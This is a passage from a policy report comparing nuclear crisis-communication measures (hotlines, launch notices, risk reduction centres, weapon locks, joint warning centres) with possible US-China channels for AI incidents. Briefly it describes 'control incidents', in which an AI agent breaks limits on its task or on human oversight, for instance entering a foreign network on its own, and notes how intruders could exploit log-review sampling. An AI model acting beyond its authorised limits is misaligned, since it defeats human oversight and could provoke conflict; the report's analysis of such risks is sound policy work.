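The memorandum obliges each government to keep its end working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. It does not require either government to send or answer messages. American negotiators had argued against trying to list every situation in which leaders might use the link.

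That freedom was useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, which Israel said they had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could see whether the aircraft did anything else. The American commentary published with the memorandum cites the fleet movements of 1967 as evidence of the link's value, though this is one participant's view. The hotline was used again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but the United States still put its forces on worldwide alert.

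The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), published by the U.S. State Department, requires the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each country must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other.

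Article 3 comes closest to a duty to report AI failures. It requires immediate notice when a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, if either event could create a risk of nuclear war. A hacker who fed false data to a warning model would be interfering with the system, so the agreement would probably apply. Whether it would apply to a mistake by the model itself is less clear. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, for example, involved neither unidentified objects nor outside interference.

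Each government also decides for itself whether an event creates a risk of war, and officials who have just cleared up an embarrassing alarm have a strong incentive to decide that it did not. Washington and Moscow could close this gap by amending the 1971 agreement, which has no end date and provides for consultations on amendments.

### Rules for ships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a collision in the Sea of Japan after the destroyer USS *Walker* tried to stop Soviet ships from disrupting flights off an American aircraft carrier. Naval staffs negotiated rules in only two nine-day sessions. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* (Smith) attributes this speed to the talks being practical and removed from politics.

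The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and interference with its formations, and it requires ships conducting surveillance to keep a safe distance. Crews signal their intentions directly to one another, without going through either capital. The navies give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review how well the rules are working. Moscow eventually signed similar agreements with eleven other NATO members, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

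Pedrozo writes that the American-Soviet agreement almost eliminated unsafe behaviour over the next forty years. This may overstate the agreement's effect, because the Russian fleet shrank after 1991 and met American ships less often. The agreement also did not prevent a collision in March 2023, when a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and the drone crashed. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, even though relations were at their worst in decades.

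### Notices from duty officers

A leaders' hotline is poorly suited to sending thousands of routine notices, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one, now Russian, is in the defence ministry. The U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) provided for satellite circuits to carry faxes between them in the sender's language. The contents stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, and staff meet at least once a year to fix problems. Either side may also send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill, so a government could report an AI incident through the centres without amending the agreement.

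The centres' staff pass on notices. They do not manage crises, and they leave negotiation to diplomats and leaders. By 2012 the American centre exchanged information with more than 55 governments and had staff on duty 24 hours a day, year-round, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

The 1971 agreement applied only to missile launches towards the other country. Under the 1972 agreement, a navy could close an area of sea for a missile test without giving the reason. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, even one that stays over the owner's territory. A notice remains valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation, or a postponement within that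 period.

A launch notice reveals little. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a quarter of an ocean, or a sea or bay, which hardly helps anyone find the submarine. The sender also chooses how large an impact area to declare. A warning crew can still compare the notice with its radar. Twenty missiles heading for Washington would not match a notice of one missile heading for a declared impact area, so a false notice would do little to disguise an attack.

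The channel has worked in wartime. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and American satellites would have seen the launch. The 1988 agreement did not apply to a missile of that range, but the Kremlin said it had warned Washington through the risk reduction centres 30 minutes beforehand, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice. No public evidence shows how American officers would have reacted without the warning, but with it they knew to expect a launch and could check the missile's course against what Russia had told them.

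The Hague Code of Conduct extends launch notices to countries outside the American-Russian agreements. Under the text in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), subscribing states announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. They also report each year how many they launched and of what class, so other members can compare the totals with the notices. SIPRI points out that the code has no means of verifying the notices or the annual reports.

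Qatar became the 145th state to subscribe to the Hague Code (HCoC) in March 2024, according to the HCoC Project Team's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026). But most subscribers have no long-range missiles to announce, and four of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) have not joined. China can still give notice when it chooses, as it did when it told Washington in advance about its September 2024 intercontinental missile test, its first into the Pacific in decades. The code also doesn't cover cruise missiles, and that gap mattered in South Asia in 2022.

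### How New START's notices ended

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The notices it required kept each side's list of the other's forces up to date. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, and reported again when it reached its destination. American satellites could then look for it. The United States reported whenever a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside the country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which put the number of notices in the first year at 1,800. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notices, or almost six a day.

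Besides helping each side count weapons, that volume of messages made routine movements familiar. An analyst who has seen hundreds of similar moves announced and carried out is less likely to mistake a bomber's flight abroad or a missile's move into storage for preparation for war. The staff at both ends also handled real messages every day, so they would have noticed quickly if the equipment had failed.

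Russia stopped sending the notices on 28 February 2023, after Vladimir Putin suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin said he did so because Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, as PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026) recounts. In response, the United States withheld its own notices from 1 June 2023. It continued to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement and major exercises under a 1989 one, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Russia also said it would keep sending launch notices.

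The two governments thus kept the notices meant to stop one side from mistaking a launch for an attack, but gave up those that helped each check the other's numbers. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but could not rule out a small excess. It also said that satellites and other national means could not replace the lost information.

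New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Accepting the offer would have preserved the limits but not necessarily restored the treaty's notices.

### A rocket, a missile and a telephone

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. In December Norway had written to its neighbours, including Russia, about the launch. The letter gave a launch window of several weeks because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. Officials in Moscow received the letter, but nobody passed it to the early-warning radar crews.

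The Black Brant XII was larger than the research rockets that usually flew from Andøya, and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. To a Russian radar crew it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single missile could start a larger attack, since a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind the radars before other missiles arrived. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard.

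Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Relations with the West were fairly good, and a nuclear war would be unlikely to begin with a single rocket, so Yeltsin had reasons to doubt the alarm whatever the radar showed. Those reasons would have been weaker in a crisis. The failure itself is clearer, because the notice reached Russia but was not passed on to the radar station. The 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow has a similar weakness. It does not oblige anyone to forward a launch notice to a radar station, whereas the hotline memorandum requires prompt delivery to the head of government. After 1995 the two countries planned a joint warning centre where their officers would work side by side.

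On 9 March 2022, during what India called routine maintenance, its air force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead. Pakistani radar followed it across the border, and about seven minutes after launch it hit the ground near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan's military described the incident publicly the next evening. India had known almost at once that something had gone wrong, but it did not acknowledge the launch until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

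India and Pakistan already had ways to notify each other. Their directors of military operations have a hotline, which their staffs use routinely. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons. But the missile India launched by accident was a cruise missile and, according to India, a conventional weapon, so neither agreement clearly required India to notify Pakistan. Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the hotline to tell them about the launch. A call might not have reached the right commander before impact, but it could still have helped in the following hours, while Pakistan was working out whether the launch was deliberate and whether another missile would follow.

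The United States has had trouble getting Chinese officials to respond. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan and made an emergency landing there. American officials, including the ambassador in Beijing, tried for hours to find Chinese counterparts who would speak to them. The two defence ministries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

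The hotline equipment worked in 2023, but China chose not to talk. Chinese officers may lack the authority to discuss an incident before the political leadership has settled its position, which would explain silence in the first hours. Some Chinese strategists also object that a dependable crisis line would encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it feel safer. Regular military talks resumed after the two presidents met in November 2023, and in September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific spoke by video with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command. That timing suggests that calls between the two militaries are most likely to go through when relations are good and the calls are least needed.

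### Messages about software

The United States says it agreed with China in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) prefers to judge the channel as a confidence-building measure. Lonergan argues that it is not arms control because it would not restrain development or shift the balance of power, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance but cautions that the technology and the rivals' relationship have both changed since then.

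This is a reasonable standard, since nobody blames the hotline for failing to reduce arsenals. But the lack of verification is a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles, because a government cannot see when its rival's software fails. The 1988 agreement does not provide for inspections either, but satellites and radars show whether a launch matches its notice, so inspections are hardly necessary.

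Round-the-clock staff would be the easiest part of the older system to copy. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that the American risk reduction centre already handles notices of international cyber incidents. In 2020 its officers worked in six languages, not including Chinese, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. An AI desk would also need engineers on call. Any trained officer can understand a notice of where a missile will land at sea, but judging whether a fault in a data-fusion program is serious takes expertise.

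Standard messages would work for AI in machines that move. A notice that a drone has stopped obeying commands could give its position and course, state whether it is armed, and leave out why the software failed, just as a submarine notice leaves out the submarine's location. The recipient could then look for the drone. A fault in warning or decision-support software has no position to report. The sender would have to describe the system itself, which governments want to hide, and the recipient would have nothing to check.

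Routine notices are harder to reproduce for AI. New START's notices covered physical events, such as a missile leaving a factory, that happened often and that satellites could sometimes see. Developers may change software every day, in secret, and most changes would not matter to a rival. Staff could stay in practice by exchanging test messages, as hotline operators do around the clock, or by rehearsing with invented incidents, but this would not give either side a record of notices that had been checked and found to be true.

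The need for a clear trigger may be the greatest difficulty. American agencies took a step towards one on 16 October 2026, when they published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions in which a highly capable AI agent breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without instructions from an operator or an adversary. The definition would cover a military agent that entered a foreign network on its own, but not a warning model that mistook a research rocket for a missile, because that model would be doing its assigned job badly. It would also exclude cases of poisoned training data if the resulting action served an adversary's instructions. The definition was written mainly for training and testing advanced agents, so it understandably misses some of the failures most likely to cause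 a nuclear false alarm.

Timing also makes these channels harder to apply to AI. Those with the strongest records mostly handle planned events, such as test launches, which the sender can announce a day or more ahead. AI failures are unplanned, more like the accidents covered by the 1971 agreement or India's accidental missile launch. American and Chinese experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* warn that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave the victim only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. States could still use the 1988 model for AI activities they plan, such as a trial of autonomous vessels near a rival's coast.

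The political conditions differ as well. Pedrozo praises the 1972 naval agreement but opposed a copy of it for the United States and China. One objection was that China lacked a navy with global reach and Washington should not treat it as though it had one, but China has since built such a navy. Another, which still holds, was that the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted their warships to sail freely, whereas Washington and Beijing disagree about what the law of the sea allows. For AI, the equivalent shared interest would be preventing a machine's error from starting a war, which both governments say they want to do.

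A state may receive a message and still misread it. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* recounts a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese players concluded that the carrier was now better placed to launch an attack and less exposed to one. This was a single exercise, and it involved a ship that both teams could see. A reassuring message about software that the other side cannot see would leave much more room for suspicion.

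A government may also fail to notice its own AI error. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* cites CNN as reporting that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public and secret information, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. Until then, no American officer could have notified Beijing of an AI incident, because none knew one had occurred.

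## When have rivals shared nuclear know-how and warning data?

States use hotlines and launch notices to tell rivals about events. On a few occasions the United States has gone further and given another nuclear-armed state the idea for a safety device, live data from the U.S. warning system, or equipment for guarding warheads. It did so mostly out of self-interest, because a Soviet or Russian missile fired by mistake would have hit the United States.

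### A lock on the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot be armed until someone enters the right code, and later models disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Designers bury the lock deep inside the weapon, so a thief would have to take the warhead apart, and probably ruin it, to get around the code.

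The United States first worried about its allies' access to its nuclear weapons. By 1960, allied aircraft in Europe were loaded with American nuclear bombs, and members of Congress who toured the bases found that a single American sentry might be all that kept a foreign pilot from a usable weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

American officials wanted Moscow to have coded locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. American scientists reportedly discussed the idea with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings, and some accounts mention a direct offer of information in 1971, the year of the accidents agreement. As far as the public record shows, the Americans explained the principle that a weapon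 can carry a lock while a distant headquarters holds the code. They had no reason to reveal the codes or the lock's position in the warhead.

How the Soviet Union used this is much harder to establish. Soviet missiles eventually had coded blocking devices controlled by the general staff. But Soviet leaders had always wanted tight central control, and in the early years they stored warheads apart from missiles under separate guard. They might well have built the locks without any American speech, and no published Soviet document credits one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the episode as cooperation between rivals, although it consisted only of a speech, some conversations and an offer. The paper draws the lesson that early contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible.

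A state may also know that a rival has locks without knowing whether it uses them. Bruce Blair, the analyst who described the Perimeter test, had served as an American missile launch officer in the 1970s. He wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied it. If Blair was right, every crew knew the code, and a Soviet planner would have had little reason to be reassured by the American locks.

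China reportedly asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) in the 1990s. The principle behind PALs had been public for thirty years by then, but China wanted the engineering details. The Clinton administration refused to share them, fearing they would reveal too much about American warheads.

### Visits between weapons laboratories

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another's sites. The Americans went to Sarov and Snezhinsk, closed cities that Soviet maps had left out. Congress had just begun paying to secure former Soviet weapons under a programme later known by the names of its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. American officials feared that unpaid guards would sell plutonium and unpaid physicists would sell their skills. Many Russian security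 officers suspected the American visitors were spies.

American and Russian laboratories began with joint scientific experiments that had little to do with weapons, such as producing extremely strong magnetic fields. They then worked on fences, radiation detectors and methods of accounting for nuclear material. The United States also paid for protective containers for moving warheads. A 1994 agreement let specialists discuss the safety and security of the warheads themselves, while each side kept its designs secret. Russia barred American visitors from many of its most sensitive buildings, which made it hard for the United States to check how Russia was using some of the equipment it had paid for.

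Reciprocal access helped rivals cooperate on nuclear security. The Stimson Center's *2000 Russian Ministry of Defense Visit to Francis E. Warren* (2020) describes a Russian delegation's tour of an American missile base and argues that such cooperation depends on exchange between equals. A Russian officer who had toured an American base could more easily justify admitting Americans to a Russian one.

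Between 1996 and 2002, specialists from both countries also worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on equipment to check the contents of sealed containers without revealing the underlying data. The equipment would measure a container's radiation and show only a green or a red light, with green meaning that the container held weapon-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. It would not display the detailed measurement, from which a physicist might have worked out the design of a warhead. The inspector would need to be sure that nobody had rigged the light, and the host would need to be sure that the machine kept no copy of the data. The governments never put the system into regular use.

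The joint work lasted about two decades, largely because both sides feared theft and because the same people kept meeting. It ended gradually as Russia grew richer and tired of being treated as an aid recipient, and as its relations with the United States soured. Russia declined to renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement in 2012. After annexing Crimea in 2014, it ended most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material.

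A smaller exchange between American and Chinese laboratories collapsed much sooner, in the late 1990s, when members of Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two countries tried again about ten years ago, opening a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. In July 2026 NTI met Chinese experts at the centre for an unofficial dialogue instead.

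### Side by side in Colorado

Older computers stored years as two digits, so some might have read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. American officials saw virtually no chance that this would fire a missile, but they worried that it might blind Russia's warning satellites or make them report a false attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. The two countries therefore arranged for Russian officers to watch American warning data, with a telephone line to Moscow.

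NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia nearly ended the plan for a joint US-Russian Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* recounts that Russia walked out of the talks in spring 1999 and came back late that summer after considerable American prodding. The two countries' defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September, and by the end of December the center was running in an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs.

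Nineteen Russian officers took part. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes crews of three Americans and three Russians, with two American military translators. Their data came from NORAD, whose underground command post was nearby. For each launch the crew would receive seven facts:

- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
- the direction of flight
- the time of impact
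- the place of impact
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

NORAD's staff processed the data first, so the Russians did not see the raw readings from American satellites and radars. Russia supplied no electronic data, though its officers could pass on information by voice if they chose. American officials had wanted feeds from both countries, but the Russians did not want to expose the strengths and weaknesses of their own system, which had decayed badly since 1991. Russia had also dropped an earlier idea of hosting American officers in Moscow on the same night.

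No event required the crews to use the telephone. They saw three short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired into Chechnya, although the centre was meant to report only launches of 500 kilometres or more. The Russian officers were reportedly as surprised as everyone else when President Yeltsin resigned on New Year's Eve.

The date change did cause trouble elsewhere. *Y2K has Little Effect on DoD, Hamre Says* (Garamone, 2000) reports that a ground station failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, and that for two to three hours American officials could not process information from one of their intelligence satellite systems. The Pentagon told reporters about it on 1 January. A senior official said that the Colorado centre had handled no incident that met its criteria, so the Pentagon's most significant failure of the night did not go through the channel that the two governments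 had set up to deal with such problems.

No false alarm occurred, so nobody learned whether the officers in Moscow would have believed their colleagues in Colorado. The centre showed that the two militaries could staff a joint watch at short notice. But it had advantages that a permanent centre would lack: its deadline could not be postponed, its work would end by mid-January, it was on American soil, and Russia had to reveal almost nothing.

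### The Moscow centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to share warning data permanently. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the detailed terms on 4 June 2000 (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center*, 2000). American and Russian officers would run the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow together, under two heads with equal rights. Unlike in Colorado, both countries would supply data, in near real time if possible. They would report their own and each other's missile launches, space rocket launches, and launches of third-country missiles that might cause confusion.

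To protect the warning systems, the negotiators agreed that neither side would say which satellite or radar had produced the data in a report. Each report would give much the same facts as in Colorado, and the data would be confidential. The outer wall would carry no national symbols.

Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the center, in a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow, would cost $7 million and be finished in June 2001. But the memorandum postponed the question of taxes and barred construction until the two sides had agreed who would be liable for damage. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the building work, according to a 2001 report on the Fox News website (2015). American officials feared setting a precedent for their projects in other countries. The change of president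 in Washington delayed the project further.

Seven years later, U.S. and Russian lawyers were still negotiating liability. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records a day of talks in Moscow. The Russian delegation asked what damage the Americans had in mind, suggesting an accident in the car park or a drunken visitor smashing the computers. By the end of the day, the Russians had provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other. But they would not exempt American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else. The head of the delegation said his ministry could not defend such immunity before parliament.

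By 2007, missile defence had become a larger obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reported that, according to two anonymous Russian officials, Moscow would lose interest in the centre if the United States put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Russia did not want to reveal technical information about its warning system to a country that was building missile defences nearby.

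Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, blames taxes and liability for the first delays and missile defence for the later ones. The legal dispute alone probably would not have ended the project. In 2006 the two governments had settled a similar dispute over a more contentious plutonium disposal scheme, which suggests that they could solve such problems when they cared enough. But the years of legal argument left time for relations to worsen. The cable about the 2008 talks went out in September, a month after Russia's war with Georgia.

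Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the exchange in 2009 and again on 24 June 2010. The original memorandum had a ten-year term, which had ended twenty days before the second promise unless the two governments had extended it without announcing it. The centre never opened, but writers still propose versions of it, including one with China in Small Wars Journal (2026).

It might not have helped. Geoffrey Forden, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2001 that Moscow would not rely on American data at a time of tension, and that Washington should instead help Russia repair its own system. In the Bayes example, a screen that the suspected attacker controls is closer to a denial than to an independent second system. It would still be stronger evidence than a bare denial, because the Americans would have to fake a continuous feed in front of Russian officers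 who could compare it with their own radar. Washington would also usually have little reason to lie about a third country's missile.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, opposed both exchanging early-warning data and repairing Russia's warning system. The exchange is meant to help when one side's sensors detect an attack that the other side does not report, but each side might then suspect the other of deceit. Officers could resolve such a conflict in quiet times, but Podvig doubted that they could in a crisis. Russian commanders also knew that their system had gaps and detected attacks late, so in peacetime they were reluctant to act on its warnings. A sudden improvement might remove that caution before they had reason to trust the equipment. Podvig preferred that both countries keep their missiles off alert most of the time, without showing each other when.

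The point about caution is persuasive, and it fits later research on people who trust automation too much. But it is a stronger objection to a sudden upgrade than to a data exchange that starts slowly, with test launches that both sides can see. A slow start would not have removed Russia's other worry, however. Podvig notes that Russian satellites could not detect missiles launched from the Pacific. If the United States had reported such a launch and Russia had not, the missing report would have confirmed the gap, even though neither side named its sensors.

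### Guards and fences for Pakistan

Pakistan became an American partner after the attacks of September 2001, but its officers distrusted Washington almost as much as a rival would. They feared that the United States wanted to locate Pakistan's weapons so it could seize or destroy them. American officials feared that terrorists, or insiders sympathetic to them, might seize a warhead.

The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detection equipment and the training of Pakistani staff in the United States. Pakistan would not say where its weapons were or let Americans into the sites to see how it used the equipment. Some Pakistani officials suspected that any American device inside a warhead might contain a hidden switch to disable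 the weapon.

American officials also debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which are locks inside warheads. Under Article I of the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan counts as such a state, despite having nuclear weapons, because it first tested a device in 1998, after the treaty's 1967 cut-off. Russia does not, so American laboratories had more freedom there. The US Atomic Energy Act separately restricts the sharing of weapon design information with any country. Fences around storage sites raise neither problem, but a PAL is part of the weapon, and the Bush administration decided against sharing the technology.

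Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this was wrong and argued that any country with nuclear weapons should get help in preventing their unauthorised use. Besides the legal objection, a reasonable argument against such help is that a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to send weapons to forces in the field, where they are easier to steal and more likely to be caught up in fighting.

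In the 1970s American specialists found a way to advise their French counterparts without handing over designs. The French described their work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. France was an ally, but Pakistan would have had to describe its warheads to people it suspected of wanting to disable them. Pakistani officials later said their engineers had developed their own code locks. No theft of a Pakistani weapon is publicly known, but outsiders cannot tell how much the American equipment helped prevent one.

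### Can a safeguard be explained without showing how to defeat it?

The principle of a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, was safe to publish because opening the lock also requires a secret code, which the owner can change. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have likewise designed ciphers that should hold even when the enemy knows everything except the key. The wiring inside a warhead is riskier to reveal, because a thief who knew it might find a way past the lock, and the owner could not change it quickly. The equivalent question for an AI safeguard is whether a government can describe it to a rival without showing the rival how to defeat it.

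RAND also worries that American help might make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer, a concern that hardly arose with locks on bombs. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting.

One way to log and review an AI system's warnings is to have the software save a record whenever it reports a possible launch. The record includes the time, the software's version number, the data it received, its conclusion and the duty officer's decision, and nobody can edit it afterwards. Within a few days, people who were not on duty compare the record with what flew and look for launches the software missed. If the same mistake keeps appearing, engineers have to correct the software or take it out of service.

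An American engineer could explain all of that to a Chinese or Russian colleague in an afternoon. The colleague would learn that the records exist and what kind of information they hold. This would be of little use to someone who wanted to fake or hide an attack, because the review takes place after the event and the description leaves out which sensors feed the software and how strong a signal triggers it. It also would not help anyone build a faster or more accurate missile.

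The engineer would have to withhold some details, such as the share of warnings that reviewers examine and the log's location on the military network. If an intruder testing false signals learned that reviewers examined only one warning in twenty, they would know that most attempts would go unnoticed. They could also use the log's location to find and erase the records. The other country can learn the lesson without these details, since it will choose its own sampling rate and keep its records on its own machines.

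The American engineer would probably never find out whether the other country had adopted the procedure, just as Americans in the 1960s could not see whether Soviet weapons had locks. But a review that caught a recurring false alarm in Russia would be useful even if the Russian government never mentioned it.

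## What do the five recognised nuclear powers tell one another?

American engineers have few official meetings at which they could explain a safeguard to Chinese and Russian colleagues. The main one is the P5 process, a series of closed consultations among nuclear officials from the five recognised nuclear powers. It began in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, after Britain's defence secretary proposed a conference on building the confidence needed for disarmament.

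The five states take turns chairing the process, usually for about a year, and decide everything by consensus. *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025) describes three shared aims: to understand one another's nuclear doctrines, to reassure other members of the NPT that the treaty still matters, and to prepare for the disarmament negotiations it requires. Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, supports the process but notes that some countries without nuclear weapons have called it a cartel. He also complains that disputes over venue, agenda and rank have long given governments an excuse to avoid more intensive talks.

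### Briefings, visits and reports

Joint statements reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describe the five powers' early exchanges. In Washington in 2012, American officials described their activities at the Nevada nuclear test site and gave the other delegations a tour of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Chinese visitors saw staff handling messages under New START, the Hague Code and a European agreement, none of which China belonged to. In Beijing in 2014, the delegations visited China's data centre for the nuclear test ban treaty. American and Russian officials also briefed the other three several times on how they were carrying out New START.

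Each of the five powers reports to the other NPT members on what it has done under the treaty. France led the work on a common outline, and the five introduced their reports to one another in Beijing in April 2014. The outline makes it easier to notice when one government has little to say under a heading, but each government writes its own report and decides what to leave out.

Senior officials met in Paris in December 2021, and in January 2022 the five leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to maintain their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use, and repeated that they were not aiming their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. The declaration does not mention AI. Its promise about targeting offers little reassurance, because a rival cannot see whether a missile holds target coordinates and crews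 can load them quickly. A promise about software would offer little reassurance for the same reasons, since a rival cannot see what software a state is running and the state can change it quickly.

### A glossary that leaves out deterrence

In 2011 the five powers set up a working group, led by China, to agree definitions of nuclear terms. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government, an earlier glossary of about 1,000 terms compiled by American and Chinese experts led to the official project. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) defines 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian, and its *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms (2022 Edition)* (2022) adds 60.

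Most of the glossary's entries concern physics, reactors and inspections. The 2015 edition defines yellowcake and gamma radiation but has only one entry under "strategic policy", nuclear parity. The 2022 edition adds three under that heading: de-targeting, declaratory policy, and promises to help a country that suffers a nuclear attack. Neither edition defines AI, early warning, command and control, or deterrence. Nor does either define strategic stability, although the five discussed it at successive conferences. The entry most closely related to human control is probably the "two-person rule", which the 2022 edition lists under nuclear security, beside the unauthorised removal of material.

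Politics probably explains these gaps better than secrecy does. Defining deterrence would reveal no secrets, but the five would have to agree on what nuclear weapons are for. A technical term such as gamma radiation is easier to agree on because no state's strategy depends on its definition.

Even some physics definitions changed in translation. Spontaneous fission happens when a heavy nucleus splits without anything striking it. The English text describes the process as otherwise the same as fission caused by a neutron, but the Russian text describes it as completely different. Another English entry, "nuclear stockpile stewardship", covers any scientific programme that keeps a country's warheads safe and effective without test explosions. The French heading instead names an American programme. These slips are unlikely to mislead a physicist, but a similar slip in a definition of human control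 could lead a government to believe that its rival had promised more than it actually had.

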